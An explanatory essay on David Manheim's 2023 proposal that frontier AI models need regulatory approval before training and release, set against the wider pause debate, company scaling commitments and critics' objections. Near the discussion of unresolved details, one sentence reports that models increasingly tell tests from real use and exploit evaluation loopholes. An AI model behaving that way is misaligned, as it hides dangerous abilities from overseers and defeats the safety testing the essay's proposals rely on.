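# David Manheim's "What's in a Pause?" and the case for approving frontier AI models before they are trained

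## The 2023 pause letter and the kinds of pause under debate

"What's in a Pause?" is an AI policy essay that David Manheim posted to the Effective Altruism Forum on 16 September 2023. The Forum is a discussion site about how to do the most good, and many of its readers worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Manheim proposed an approval regime, under which nobody could train or release a large model until a regulator had reviewed and accepted it. He rejected pauses of a fixed length. The essay was one of three that opened a week of debate prompted by a public letter from March 2023. By then people were using the word "pause" for several very different policies.

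The policies mostly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones existing at the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023 but no longer is. Companies train these models by having computers repeatedly adjust them using a large body of data. Training compute is the total number of calculations this takes. It measures a model's scale only roughly, but a company can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model does. A moratorium is a binding ban that lasts until stated conditions are met or lawmakers change the rule.

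### The letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, about a week after GPT-4 came out. Its signatories called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If the labs could not arrange that quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

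The signatories also wanted labs and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors and strict enough that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, they wanted policymakers to set up AI regulators, track large stocks of computing power, and make developers liable for harm. Other AI research and the use of products already on the market could continue.

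The phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" has no obvious meaning for a model that has not been trained yet. Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that most researchers regarded training compute as a good proxy for power. A pause could therefore apply to training runs above a compute threshold, though they did not specify one. They also conceded that the governance measures they listed would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and hoped the pause would help build the political will for them.

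Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories at launch, among them Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By 5 May there were 27,565, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, and a few employees of DeepMind, Google's AI lab. The Institute's list of prominent signatories includes the chief executive of Stability AI but not those of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic, whose agreement a voluntary pause most needed. Some early signatures were fake, which the Institute blamed on a leak before it was ready to check names.

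The labs did not pause. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), staff pointed to hearings in the US Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and a tougher draft of the European Union's AI law. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, was less positive: "No new laws have passed." By then the Institute was recommending that governments license the deployment of powerful systems only after developers had proved them safe. This resembles Manheim's approval regime, though Manheim would also have required approval for training.

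### The debate week

Ben West organised the Forum's debate and announced it on 8 September. In the announcement, *Debate series*, West (2023) wrote that the letter was unlikely to pause anything but had drawn attention to slowing AI as a way to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. West borrowed the format loosely from Cato Unbound, an online magazine that publishes essays in reply to one another. Three posts would appear on 16 September, followed by one a day, each from a different author. Participants would comment on each other's work, and readers could post their own essays.

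Eleven people agreed to take part in a personal capacity. Manheim came from ALTER, a small Israeli research organisation. Matthew Barnett (Epoch AI), Zach Stein-Perlman (AI Impacts), Buck Shlegeris (Redwood Research) and Rob Bensinger (Machine Intelligence Research Institute) worked at groups that study AI or its risks. Thomas Larsen worked at the Center for AI Policy, Nora Belrose was from EleutherAI, which builds open models, and Quintin Pope was from Oregon State University. Holly Elmore was campaigning for a pause. An anonymous professor and an anonymous researcher at a major AI lab also joined. Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, agreed to sum up at the end.

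West asked Manheim for an overview of what a pause would include and how it would work, with some possible concrete steps, so his essay had to describe a pause as well as make a case. Belrose was to cover the risks of pausing, and Larsen was to offer a policy proposal. The EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* page also lists a second essay by Manheim, "How could a moratorium fail?", dated 22 September, and Alexander's summary, dated 10 October.

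The participants could not assume that they all meant the same thing by "pause." Commenting on West's announcement, Stein-Perlman told readers that the term, when undefined, most likely meant a government policy stopping training runs above a compute threshold. That definition specifies what would stop, but not when or for how long.

### Three kinds of pause

Alexander's summary has its own classification, but most of the proposals in the debate fall under three headings.

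| Kind of pause | What starts it | Who decides | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-term pause | An agreement or law, whatever current models can do | Developers, or governments if developers refuse | A set date |
| Conditional pause | A model shows a specified danger | The developer, an auditor or a regulator, depending on the version | Safeguards against that danger |
| Indefinite halt | A law or treaty, before any particular model has shown a danger | Governments | A judgement that the technology is safe to resume |

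The March letter belongs in the top row, although its signatories asked for a pause of "at least" six months. Their request did not require a lab to stay paused if the safety protocols were unfinished when the six months ended.

An indefinite halt would restrict much more. The anonymous lab researcher sketched a version that would forbid new frontier training, new training algorithms, better chip designs and even some study of existing models. The researcher ranked this among the best outcomes available, because a world able to coordinate so well could probably handle its other problems too, but set it aside as unrealistic. Bensinger argued for a long halt in earnest, and a 2025 draft treaty would write one into international law. Manheim's approval regime does not fit neatly in any row, because it would ban frontier training by default and have a regulator lift the ban one model at a time.

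Nobody in the debate defended a six-month pause on its own. One reason is overhang, the unused hardware or methods that build up during a pause and allow a sudden jump in capability when it ends. Suppose, for illustration, that the largest training run a company can afford quadruples every year. Without a pause, developers train models of 1 unit now, 4 units next year and 16 the year after, and everyone learns something from each. If a pause holds them at 1 unit for two years while chips accumulate, the first model afterwards uses 16 units, and nobody has worked with a model of 4. If better methods also double the value of each unit every year, the jump is effectively sixty-fourfold.

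By the same arithmetic, the jump after six months would be much smaller, a little under threefold. Overhang is therefore a fairly weak objection to the pause the letter's signatories requested. It is a stronger objection to the obvious fix, which is to make the pause longer and change nothing else. The Institute's own staff admitted that six months was too short to build the institutions the signatories wanted, but each extra year makes the restart more abrupt without giving any assurance that it is safe.

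My figures would be too high if companies stopped buying chips they could not fully use, or if the pause slowed research into methods. They also don't address a separate problem, which is that a fixed cap on training compute would block fewer dangerous projects over time. The anonymous researcher assumed that the resources needed to build a catastrophically dangerous model would fall by half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly a factor of three. On that assumption, a government would have to cut its cap tenfold in two years to keep blocking the same projects.

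### Pausing when a test fails

In "Aim for conditional pauses", posted on 25 September, the anonymous researcher proposed letting development continue until standard tests found a danger. One example used the work of ARC Evals, a group that tested whether models could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help. If a model could do 80% of the subtasks this required with 80% reliability, its developer would have to stop development until it could show that the associated risks would not arise.

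The researcher saw several advantages in stopping later. Safety researchers could study more powerful models before the stop, and society would get some practice in dealing with them. Political support should grow as evidence of danger accumulates, which could make the eventual pause longer. No company would have to give up something it is already doing. The researcher granted that an unconditional pause is easier to explain to the public and harder for companies to game, and that a conditional one might start too late, but thought a cautious trigger could make that last risk tiny. The researcher disagreed specifically with Manheim's essay about timing, arguing that regulators should judge a model's safety after training, not before.

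Otto, a commenter on West's announcement, had already made the opposing argument that a pause has to follow anyway if a test finds a serious danger, so the choice is mainly about timing. Otto added that companies, governments and the public may need years to agree on how to stop, and that waiting for a failed test would leave this work until the last possible moment. Another commenter, tommcgrath, replied that every round of tests produces information, and that some results could persuade sceptics of regulation, including tommcgrath. Both points seem right to me, and they are compatible if governments set up the means of stopping before any test has failed. A conditional pause is much less attractive without that preparation.

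The most detailed plan for such machinery at the time came from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation known as GovAI. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, dated 30 September 2023, set out a procedure in five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons.
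2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, and stops developing and deploying similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models too.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes only once the model reaches a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the threshold that triggered the pause.

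Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who can make a developer comply. In the first and weakest, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure, and each decides for itself when to resume. In the second, they sign a contract with one another and decide collectively. In the third, they all hire the same auditor and wait for its permission to resume. In the fourth, the law requires the pause and a regulator decides when it ends. Alaga and Schuett thought the shared auditor was the best compromise between what was desirable and what was feasible, though they wanted legal requirements eventually. They liked the voluntary version least, because a single developer that stayed out might cause severe harm.

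They did not say how dangerous a result must be to trigger a pause, or how similar another company's model must be to fall under it. They acknowledged that no empirical evidence yet supported the benefits they listed. They also worried that an agreement among rivals to stop work could count as an illegal restraint of trade in the United States or the European Union, and suggested passing information through an auditor or regulator to lower that risk. They warned that a pause could create an overhang, because developers confined to small models might perfect techniques that later produced a big jump, so a pause would have to slow research on capabilities as well as deployment.

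### Company commitments since 2023

While the debate was still running, Anthropic adopted a conditional pause on its own in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

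That commitment lasted until 24 February 2026, when Anthropic replaced it. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge partly because, in one executive's words, it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, gives the same reason more fully, stating that if one developer stops while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace. Alaga and Schuett had seen nearly the same weakness in voluntary pausing.

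Anthropic now makes a narrower promise to delay development in two situations, both involving a model that can automate its research staff's work or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses that lead. If all its competitors at that level can already make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. Neither situation includes a close race against a careless rival, where a pause would hurt Anthropic most. Anthropic has clarified that it can still pause whenever it sees fit, but it has not committed to doing so in other situations. It now thinks the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all frontier developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate.

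Companies have talked more about slowing down since then. In September, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace of development. But their proposals depended on collaboration and some government regulation, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026). In October, the White House and several leading companies released a joint commitment on frontier AI, which *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes as a voluntary step towards self-regulation.

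Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, so it was not a conditional pause in the 2023 sense. Amodei's essay also proposes legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists proposals that include outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies and a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI.

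## Manheim's proposal: no training or release without approval

Manheim described his proposal in two texts. The essay of 16 September sets out what a moratorium should include and what governments should do first. It also proposes a trigger law, which would be passed now but whose ban would take effect later. The follow-up of 22 September, "How could a moratorium fail?", mostly replies to critics, but it opens with a clearer account of the approval process.

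### Why one country could not do it alone

In his first essay, *What's in a Pause?*, Manheim (2023) accepted that people disagree about how dangerous AI will become, since governments will have to decide before that dispute is settled. He argued that nobody could monitor an immediate temporary pause, let alone enforce it, even if most parties agreed to one. He also argued that if a single company or country announced a halt, others would have little reason to believe it without assurances, and that even a sincere halt would probably let the race continue and help the least responsible developers. He therefore favoured a multilateral agreement centred on countries and international corporations, though he did not want governments to wait for one before acting at home.

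Under Manheim's proposal, GPT-4 and other existing systems would remain in use, academics could continue studying them, and safety research could continue as long as it did not involve building something dangerous. Developers could also go ahead with new systems after reasonably demonstrating that the risk was low, though Manheim conceded that it was unclear how they would do this.

### Three tiers, registration and existing law

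The same essay calls for standards that sort future models into three tiers. Developers could not build unacceptable models, would need approval for high-risk ones, and could deploy low-risk ones freely. Manheim declined to say exactly where the lines should fall, but he gave examples that clearly belong in the unacceptable tier, such as a self-driving system that targets pedestrians, or any model that risks being a "black ball", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. He wanted to regulate model size because he thought larger models gain abilities unpredictably and may therefore be dangerous by default.

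He adapted the tiers from the European Union's AI Act, which was still under negotiation. The Act has four levels of risk, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act*, and they apply to uses of AI. Social scoring is illegal, for example, and a system that screens job applicants has to meet strict requirements before it can enter the EU market. Manheim wanted to classify the models themselves, which is harder because the same general-purpose model can screen job applicants and write spam filters. The final Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models. According to Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), it presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10 trillion trillion calculations. Developers whose models cross that threshold have extra obligations, whereas Manheim wanted them to need permission.

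Manheim proposed that each country start with registration while international negotiations continued. He wanted some form of monitoring and reporting for every group that developed, deployed or used a system larger than GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Developers would register their training data, their methods for reducing bias and preventing misuse, and the intended applications. They would also register in advance the abilities they expected the model to have. The rules would also cover smaller models in risky fields, and programs that let a model reason and act autonomously, such as AutoGPT, would need specific human oversight. He thought consumer protection law already gave governments much of the authority they needed.

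This would have been a bigger job than it may have looked in 2023. By May 2025, at least 324 models had probably passed 0.1 trillion trillion training calculations, roughly GPT-3's scale, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Registering that many models is still manageable because it only requires paperwork, but reviewing hundreds of them would be harder.

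Manheim also wanted governments to enforce existing laws. Market manipulation, incitement to violence and election interference are illegal with or without AI, but he argued that authorities could not trace most misuse because they did not know who was building or running the systems. As a stopgap, he suggested joint and several liability for misuse, copyright violation and illegal discrimination. Under that rule, a victim can recover the whole loss from the developer, the user or the company that built the application, and those three then divide the cost among themselves. Manheim expected this to give companies a motive to help write clearer rules.

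### The trigger law

None of these measures would stop anyone from training a more powerful model. To prevent that, Manheim called on every country to immediately pass a law banning, from 2025, the training or deployment of any AI system larger than GPT-4 unless an international body with the authority to reject applications had reviewed it. The ban would last until international governance with mandatory review was in place.

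Manheim admitted that the law would do little about AI's immediate harms and economic effects, and gave this as his reason for proposing it. Legislatures would otherwise spend their time on jobs, fairness and copyright and never reach the larger risks, which a date fixed in law would force them to address.

The trigger law would put every model larger than GPT-4 in at least the approval tier, whatever its purpose. It is much cruder than the standards Manheim wanted in the long run, but a legislature could pass it without first agreeing on them.

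The wording creates a problem for models trained between 2023 and 2025. Manheim promised that existing systems would not be withdrawn, but the ban covers deployment as well as training. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B, both released in 2024, each took nearly twice as much training compute as GPT-4. On a literal reading, deploying either model would have become illegal on January 1, 2025, unless the new body had already reviewed it. Meta had already made Llama's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) publicly downloadable, so no government could have recalled every copy. A workable law would need either an exemption for such models or an earlier start date.

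### Two reviews

The essay proposes banning both training and deployment without review, but it does not make clear whether one review would cover both. The follow-up calls for two separate reviews. Nobody could train a potentially dangerous system until reviewers had evaluated its likely risks, and nobody could release it until testing had shown it to be safe. Manheim compared this to the rules for buildings. A builder submits plans, officials check that they are safe, up to code and legal, and inspectors visit the finished building before anyone may use it. He offered the comparison partly to reject the idea that he wanted to treat AI systems like nuclear weapons.

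The follow-up also differs from the essay in relying on an international treaty, backed by a compliance and verification regime that would make secret development unlikely. Manheim thought even the strongest proposals of this kind would not require much more than halting production of high-end chips, monitoring chip factories and stopping a very small number of people from doing what they want. National regulation and industry standards would continue alongside the treaty. Whoever wanted to build a system would bear the burden of proof, and could go ahead if the system met the criteria or passed review.

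The comparison with buildings works well for the order of events, but officials would learn less from a training plan than from a building's drawings. An engineer can calculate from a drawing whether a beam will hold, whereas nobody can predict a model's abilities from its training plan with similar confidence. Manheim stressed how unpredictable larger models are. In the first review, officials could still check the developer's security, safeguards and predictions, and refuse a project if the developer had no credible way to handle a bad surprise. But most of the evidence about the model itself would have to come from the second review.

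*Certified Safe* (2024), a much more detailed scheme than Manheim's for approving frontier models in the United States, gives one reason to intervene before training, which is that a trained model can be stolen or used irresponsibly by its own developer. The scheme borrows mainly from the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A developer would need authorisation before training and would have to submit the model's details, a timetable, estimates of how its abilities would progress and proof of agreed security measures. While training ran under supervision, the regulator would write a list of requirements and the developer would plan experiments to meet each one. Release would depend on the results. Manheim's sketch has no equivalent to this stage of supervised training, when the regulator could learn the most about whether the developer's predictions were accurate.

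### A company applies in 2025

Suppose enough countries had passed the trigger law, and a company wanted to train a model in 2025 with ten times GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 21 trillion trillion calculations, so the new model would take about 210 trillion trillion. Companies were already training models this large by then. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, took 460 trillion trillion, or about 22 times as many as GPT-4.

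If the international body exists, combining the two texts gives roughly this sequence:

1. The company registers the project with its own government and states what it expects the model to be able to do.
2. It applies to the international body, which evaluates the likely risks. If the body refuses, training may not begin.
3. If the body approves, the company trains the model.
4. Testers examine the finished model. They can compare its abilities with those the company predicted, and a large mismatch would itself be a warning.
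5. The company may release the model if the tests show it to be safe. If they don't, it may not.

A refusal at the last step would be expensive because the company would already have paid for training. Manheim did not say whether the company would then have to delete the model or lock it away, or whether it could keep using the model internally. This matters because *Certified Safe* lists covert internal use among the ways a developer could evade an approval scheme.

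Now suppose that negotiations have dragged on and there is no international body to review the company's application. The law bans every model above the threshold that such a body has not reviewed, so all models above the threshold are banned, including this one. The company could still train a model no larger than GPT-4. To train anything bigger, it would have to wait for governments to finish the treaty or lobby them to do so.

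This default is the most distinctive part of the design. When an ordinary regulator opens late, companies usually carry on in the meantime and benefit from the delay. Under the trigger law, delay would hurt them, so the companies best able to obstruct a treaty would have a reason to want one.

But the incentive has limits. The ban would apply only in countries that had passed it, so a company might move its training elsewhere, and Manheim's request that every country pass it was ambitious. A legislature could also repeal the law in late 2024, when its drawbacks became obvious, and would be especially tempted to if rival countries had passed nothing. Or governments could satisfy the law by setting up a body that had the authority to reject applications but almost never used it. The trigger law has no protection against weak criteria, though Manheim wrote in the follow-up that they worried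 him much more than overly strict ones.

### How an indefinite ban could end

In the first essay, Manheim wrote that he could not support any concrete proposal for a pause, temporary or permanent, but he also wrote that the moratorium on each type of dangerous model development would be indefinite.

These positions are more compatible than they sound. Manheim objected that existing proposals had no clear criteria, no support from the companies and countries that would have to comply, and no reasonable way to monitor compliance. Governments could create all three, and most of his essay is about how to do so. Registration would provide the monitoring, for instance, and negotiation would produce the criteria and the support. He wanted institutions that could stop a project, with about fifteen months to set them up before the ban took effect.

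Manheim used "indefinite" to mean that the ban would have no set end date, not that it would last forever. AI safety experts would help govern it and might gradually agree that a certain type of system was safe enough. The rules for that type would then be relaxed while the others stayed in place. Manheim thought a fixed policy would soon fall behind the technology, so he wanted a body that could keep making decisions. In the follow-up, he rejected fixed-term pauses more bluntly, as useless and damaging, partly because of the overhang they could create.

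If no reviewing body had existed when 2025 began, the trigger law would have halted all training above GPT-4's scale indefinitely, with no criteria for ending the halt except the creation of that body. This is very close to the kind of pause Manheim said he could not support. He could reply that the threat of such a halt would push governments to create the body. That may be true, but then the plan depends on governments believing the threat and acting in time.

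### What Manheim left open

Manheim began the first essay by arguing that there is little point in agreeing or disagreeing with a policy that has no details. He specified what would happen without a review, but was vague about the review itself. When a commenter, Lukas Gloor, suggested ways to limit computing power, Manheim replied that these were good points about implementation but did not bear on whether to have a moratorium. Leaving out details is reasonable in an opening essay, but some of the missing ones would change which models the law covered.

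The plainest example is the word "larger". It could refer to a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, or to its training compute, which depends roughly on parameters multiplied by the amount of data. A developer who halved the parameters and quadrupled the data would have a model that was smaller by the first measure and larger by the second. Compute is probably the better choice, but OpenAI published neither figure for GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites competition and safety as the reasons for withholding them. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's compute from the training hardware and duration, and labels the estimate low-precision. For some other models it has to infer compute from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. GPT-4 Turbo, at an estimated 22 trillion trillion calculations, could have used more compute than GPT-4 or less. Lawmakers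 would do better to set the threshold as a number than to define it by naming a product.

A fixed threshold for training compute would not stay adequate for long, because developers can also make a model more capable after training by having it reason longer or choose among many answers. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes this as a threat to the whole approach of using training thresholds, since a model below the threshold might match those above it. Ansari gives an illustration in which an ability that would normally take 100 trillion trillion training calculations takes only 1 trillion trillion with enough extra computing at the time of use. At that ratio, the company in the example could get the abilities it wanted from a model with a tenth of GPT-4's training compute, without applying for approval. The ratio is hypothetical, and the paper notes that many of the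 techniques stopped helping beyond a certain point. Ansari still considers training thresholds useful for deciding which models deserve a closer look, but Manheim's trigger law relies on one for much more than that.

He also did not say what evidence would prove a model safe. *Certified Safe* is far more specific about procedure, but it too lists writing a complete set of requirements, and designing experiments that reliably show a model meets them, as major challenges. The problem has since become harder in at least one respect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. If testing cannot show that a model is safe, a strict reading of Manheim's burden of proof would keep the model off the market,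 and the approval regime would work as a halt until testing improved enough.

Manheim mentioned safety experts, governance experts and specialists in particular fields as members of the international body. He did not say who would appoint them, how they would vote, how quickly they would have to decide or whether a company could appeal. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024), a later paper, argued that simply creating standards for auditing AI can do harm, because inconsistent standards proliferate and people ignore them. It proposed a standing board to keep audit methods up to date. Such a board could supply the missing tests, but somebody else would still have to decide which results were good enough.

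### Larsen's plan

Thomas Larsen's "Policy ideas for mitigating AI risk" appeared on the EA Forum eighteen minutes after Manheim's essay, according to the times listed there. Like Manheim, Larsen wanted a regulator that could refuse individual projects and thought a pause would achieve little without lasting institutions. He put the chance that AI would be capable of causing a catastrophe by 2030 above 20%, but was not calling for a pause at the time.

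Larsen would have started with a federal agency in the United States, which then had a substantial lead. The agency would track advanced chips and license the most advanced systems. In an emergency, it could order a company to stop a dangerous project, or begin a moratorium that the President and eventually Congress would confirm. Other countries would set up their own regulators as their developers approached the danger level, and an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would set common safety standards. Under Manheim's trigger law, the international body itself reviews the models. Larsen's version would be easier to begin because it needs only one legislature, but until that legislature acted, nothing would stop a company from training any model it wanted.

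Larsen dealt with model size better than Manheim did. He agreed that regulators cannot reliably predict a model's abilities before training, so he proposed combining several rough indicators, including compute, parameters, cost and predicted abilities, which the agency could revise. Developers of plainly harmless systems, such as weather models, could use a short form to leave the process quickly. Manheim's trigger law would send any large enough model to the international body, including a weather model.

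Like the anonymous lab researcher, Larsen thought any compute limit would have to fall over time. In a simplified model, he assumed that the compute needed to build a dangerous system shrinks by a factor of about 2.5 each year as methods improve, while the compute available to labs grows fourfold, so the gap between them shrinks tenfold each year. If a dangerous system needed a thousand times more compute than any lab had, labs could build one in three years. At the same rate of improvement in methods, if a dangerous system needed a thousand times GPT-4's compute in 2023, it would need less than GPT-4's by about 2031, and the trigger law would no longer cover every dangerous model. Manheim's international body could lower the limit before then, if it existed and had the power to do so.

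Both plans depend heavily on the quality of the regulator. A commenter on Larsen's post pointed out that the policy would be great if the agency could tell safe training runs from dangerous ones and poor if it couldn't, which makes a proposal that leaves so much to the agency hard to judge. Larsen did suggest some protections, including conflict-of-interest rules, independent licensing judges, and a public-interest section to draw attention to dangers the agency had neglected.

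## Objections from the debate and Manheim's replies

Manheim drew criticism from both sides. Rob Bensinger wanted a longer halt than Manheim did and cared less about how it came about. Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett thought a serious pause would probably do more harm than good. Manheim answered them in comment threads and in his follow-up essay, and he conceded several points.

### Bensinger: even a short stop is worth having

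In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, Bensinger (2023) agreed with much of the essay, including the need for a multilateral agreement. He wanted governments to enforce a decades-long pause, because he thought that nobody knew how to make smarter-than-human AI safe and that a few years would not be enough to find out.

The two differed over what to support in the meantime. Manheim had called voluntary pauses a distraction and suspected that companies would use one as a "smokescreen" while they kept working and slightly delayed their releases. Bensinger was less cynical. He thought he could easily be 75% confident that a suspension was real if DeepMind announced it in concrete detail, though 95% would be hard. He also objected to Manheim withholding support from proposals that companies and countries had not backed, because good ideas rarely gain support if everyone waits for others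 to back them first.

Manheim replied that he did not see how a pause of six months or two years would help unless disaster was closer than that. Companies that know when a pause will end can keep building infrastructure and preparing data, then combine everything they have learned in a much larger model, which would create an overhang. Under an approval regime, they could not be sure of getting permission, so the same investments might be wasted. This is probably the best argument for approval over a fixed-term pause, but it works only if companies expect the regulator to refuse some applications.

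Bensinger was not persuaded. He argued that even if a two-year pause delayed dangerous AI by only six months, governments would have that extra time to act, and a first pause might make a more ambitious one easier to imagine. He accepted that progress might be more abrupt afterwards, but thought that if smarter-than-human AI was three years away, researchers had no prospect of solving alignment in time, whether or not progress was smooth.

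Manheim answered with a hypothetical in which a pause delays dangerous AI by six months, from three years to three and a half. He would prefer a 50% chance of controlling AI after three years without a pause to a 10% chance after a two-year pause and only 18 months of further development.

The drop from 50% to 10% is steeper than the lost working time can explain. Suppose safety researchers learn nothing during the pause, and their chance of success is proportional to the time they spend working while AI advances. Halving that time would halve the chance, to 25%. The chance would fall to 10% only if the jump after the pause also made AI much harder to control. That is possible, but Manheim offered no evidence for the size of the effect, and any useful work during the two years would raise the chance of success.

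The comparison also leaves out Bensinger's main hope, which was that a short pause would lead to a lasting one. If a lasting regime would give a 90% chance of success, then with Manheim's numbers the short pause is the better bet when it has more than a 50% chance of producing that regime. That threshold falls to about 38% if the chance of success after a failed pause is 25% instead of 10%. Manheim also described a thorough pessimist, who thinks the chance of disaster is 99.95% without the pause and 99.99% with it. For that person, the threshold is below one in 2,000. So the disagreement is mostly about how bad the odds are without a pause, and Manheim did not understand how anyone could be so confident that they were hopeless.

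Manheim gave a reason to doubt that one pause would lead to another. Once the first expired, governments would need new evidence to take stronger action, but the pause would have slowed the progress that produces such evidence. They might then see a sudden jump in progress and take years to respond, unless they already had a plan. Manheim also said that nobody should be allowed to take his hypothetical bet. He thought even a 0.05% chance of disaster was a good reason to let other people check a developer's work.

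### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has delayed the pretraining, or initial training, of its next model, which is a small real example of a stop with an expected end. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but argues that companies need to slow down. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei describes six weeks as "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

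The six-week delay probably does little to postpone the dangers, even if six weeks may be a lot of time in that race. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a model-based estimate from the AI Futures Project that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The forecasting group thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic has not stopped its research, so it can use the time to improve the methods it will apply in January.

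A much shorter restriction may do more if it applies to research. Amodei proposes a waiting period after a company trains a new frontier model, during which it could not use the model to help develop more capable ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic kept this up the whole time AI was taking over AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. Manheim left open whether companies may use unreleased models internally, which could matter a great deal if these estimates are right.

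The estimates support Manheim's claim that companies make good use of a stop when they know roughly when it will end. They don't settle his dispute with Bensinger, because they come from one group's model of one company postponing one stage of its work, whereas the March 2023 letter asked all labs to stop training their largest systems. They also measure only time, and Anthropic could achieve its goals of improving security and alignment without postponing dangerous capabilities at all. Nobody knows yet whether the delay will make other companies or governments more willing to stop.

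Under StanislavKrym's post, a commenter called Archimedes revived Manheim's suspicion of a smokescreen, asking whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, thought an employee would expose a deception that blatant. Anthropic has begun to work with outside evaluators who have roughly the access of employees, and they could give better assurance than either commenter's guess. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a similar point to Fortune (2026) about earlier slowdowns when he called for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

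Lifland's group would prefer something closer to Bensinger's position. It wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, followed by a determined attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Development would resume, as slowly as possible, only if negotiations failed and China seemed set on racing. This plan would address one of Manheim's complaints about short pauses, because governments would know from the start what the time was for.

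### Belrose: a pause would leak or require tyranny

Belrose's essay, "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire", lists many harms she expected from a pause, which Alexander (2023) quotes in *Pause For Thought*, his summary of the debate. She expected illegal labs in participating countries to train models remotely on hardware elsewhere. The least cautious researchers would go to work for labs in countries that had not paused, and those countries would invest heavily to get ahead. Law-abiding companies would look for loopholes, such as models with fewer parameters than GPT-4 that used them more efficiently. Enforcement would get harder every year as hardware became cheaper and smaller. Belrose thought most treaties of this kind fail, and that a successful one would involve some degree of global tyranny.

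Manheim agreed that a treaty would almost certainly fail at its most extreme goals, such as stopping progress completely or controlling countries that refused to comply, but he thought it could still do a lot of good. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty did not stop North Korea, but he credited it with slowing the spread of the technology, and most of the weapons programmes of the 1970s did not continue. He found it bizarre to suppose that a treaty negotiation could grow into a world dictatorship without anyone noticing and stopping it, since every country wants to keep some sovereignty. Alexander also thought the fear of tyranny was silly, since treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or because they don't work.

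Manheim's argument about tyranny is stronger than his critics', but leaks are a harder problem. A nuclear treaty that fails to restrain one country leaves the world with one more nuclear power, but if a single badly built AI system could cause a catastrophe everywhere, an AI treaty with one serious leak would only buy time. Manheim expected any treaty to let its members resume development if outsiders were clearly racing ahead. This would protect members from falling behind, but the restrictions would lapse when the danger was greatest. Belrose similarly predicted that progress outside the agreement would set a deadline for ending the pause. As a partial solution, Alexander suggested negotiating a treaty and signing it only if enough other countries did.

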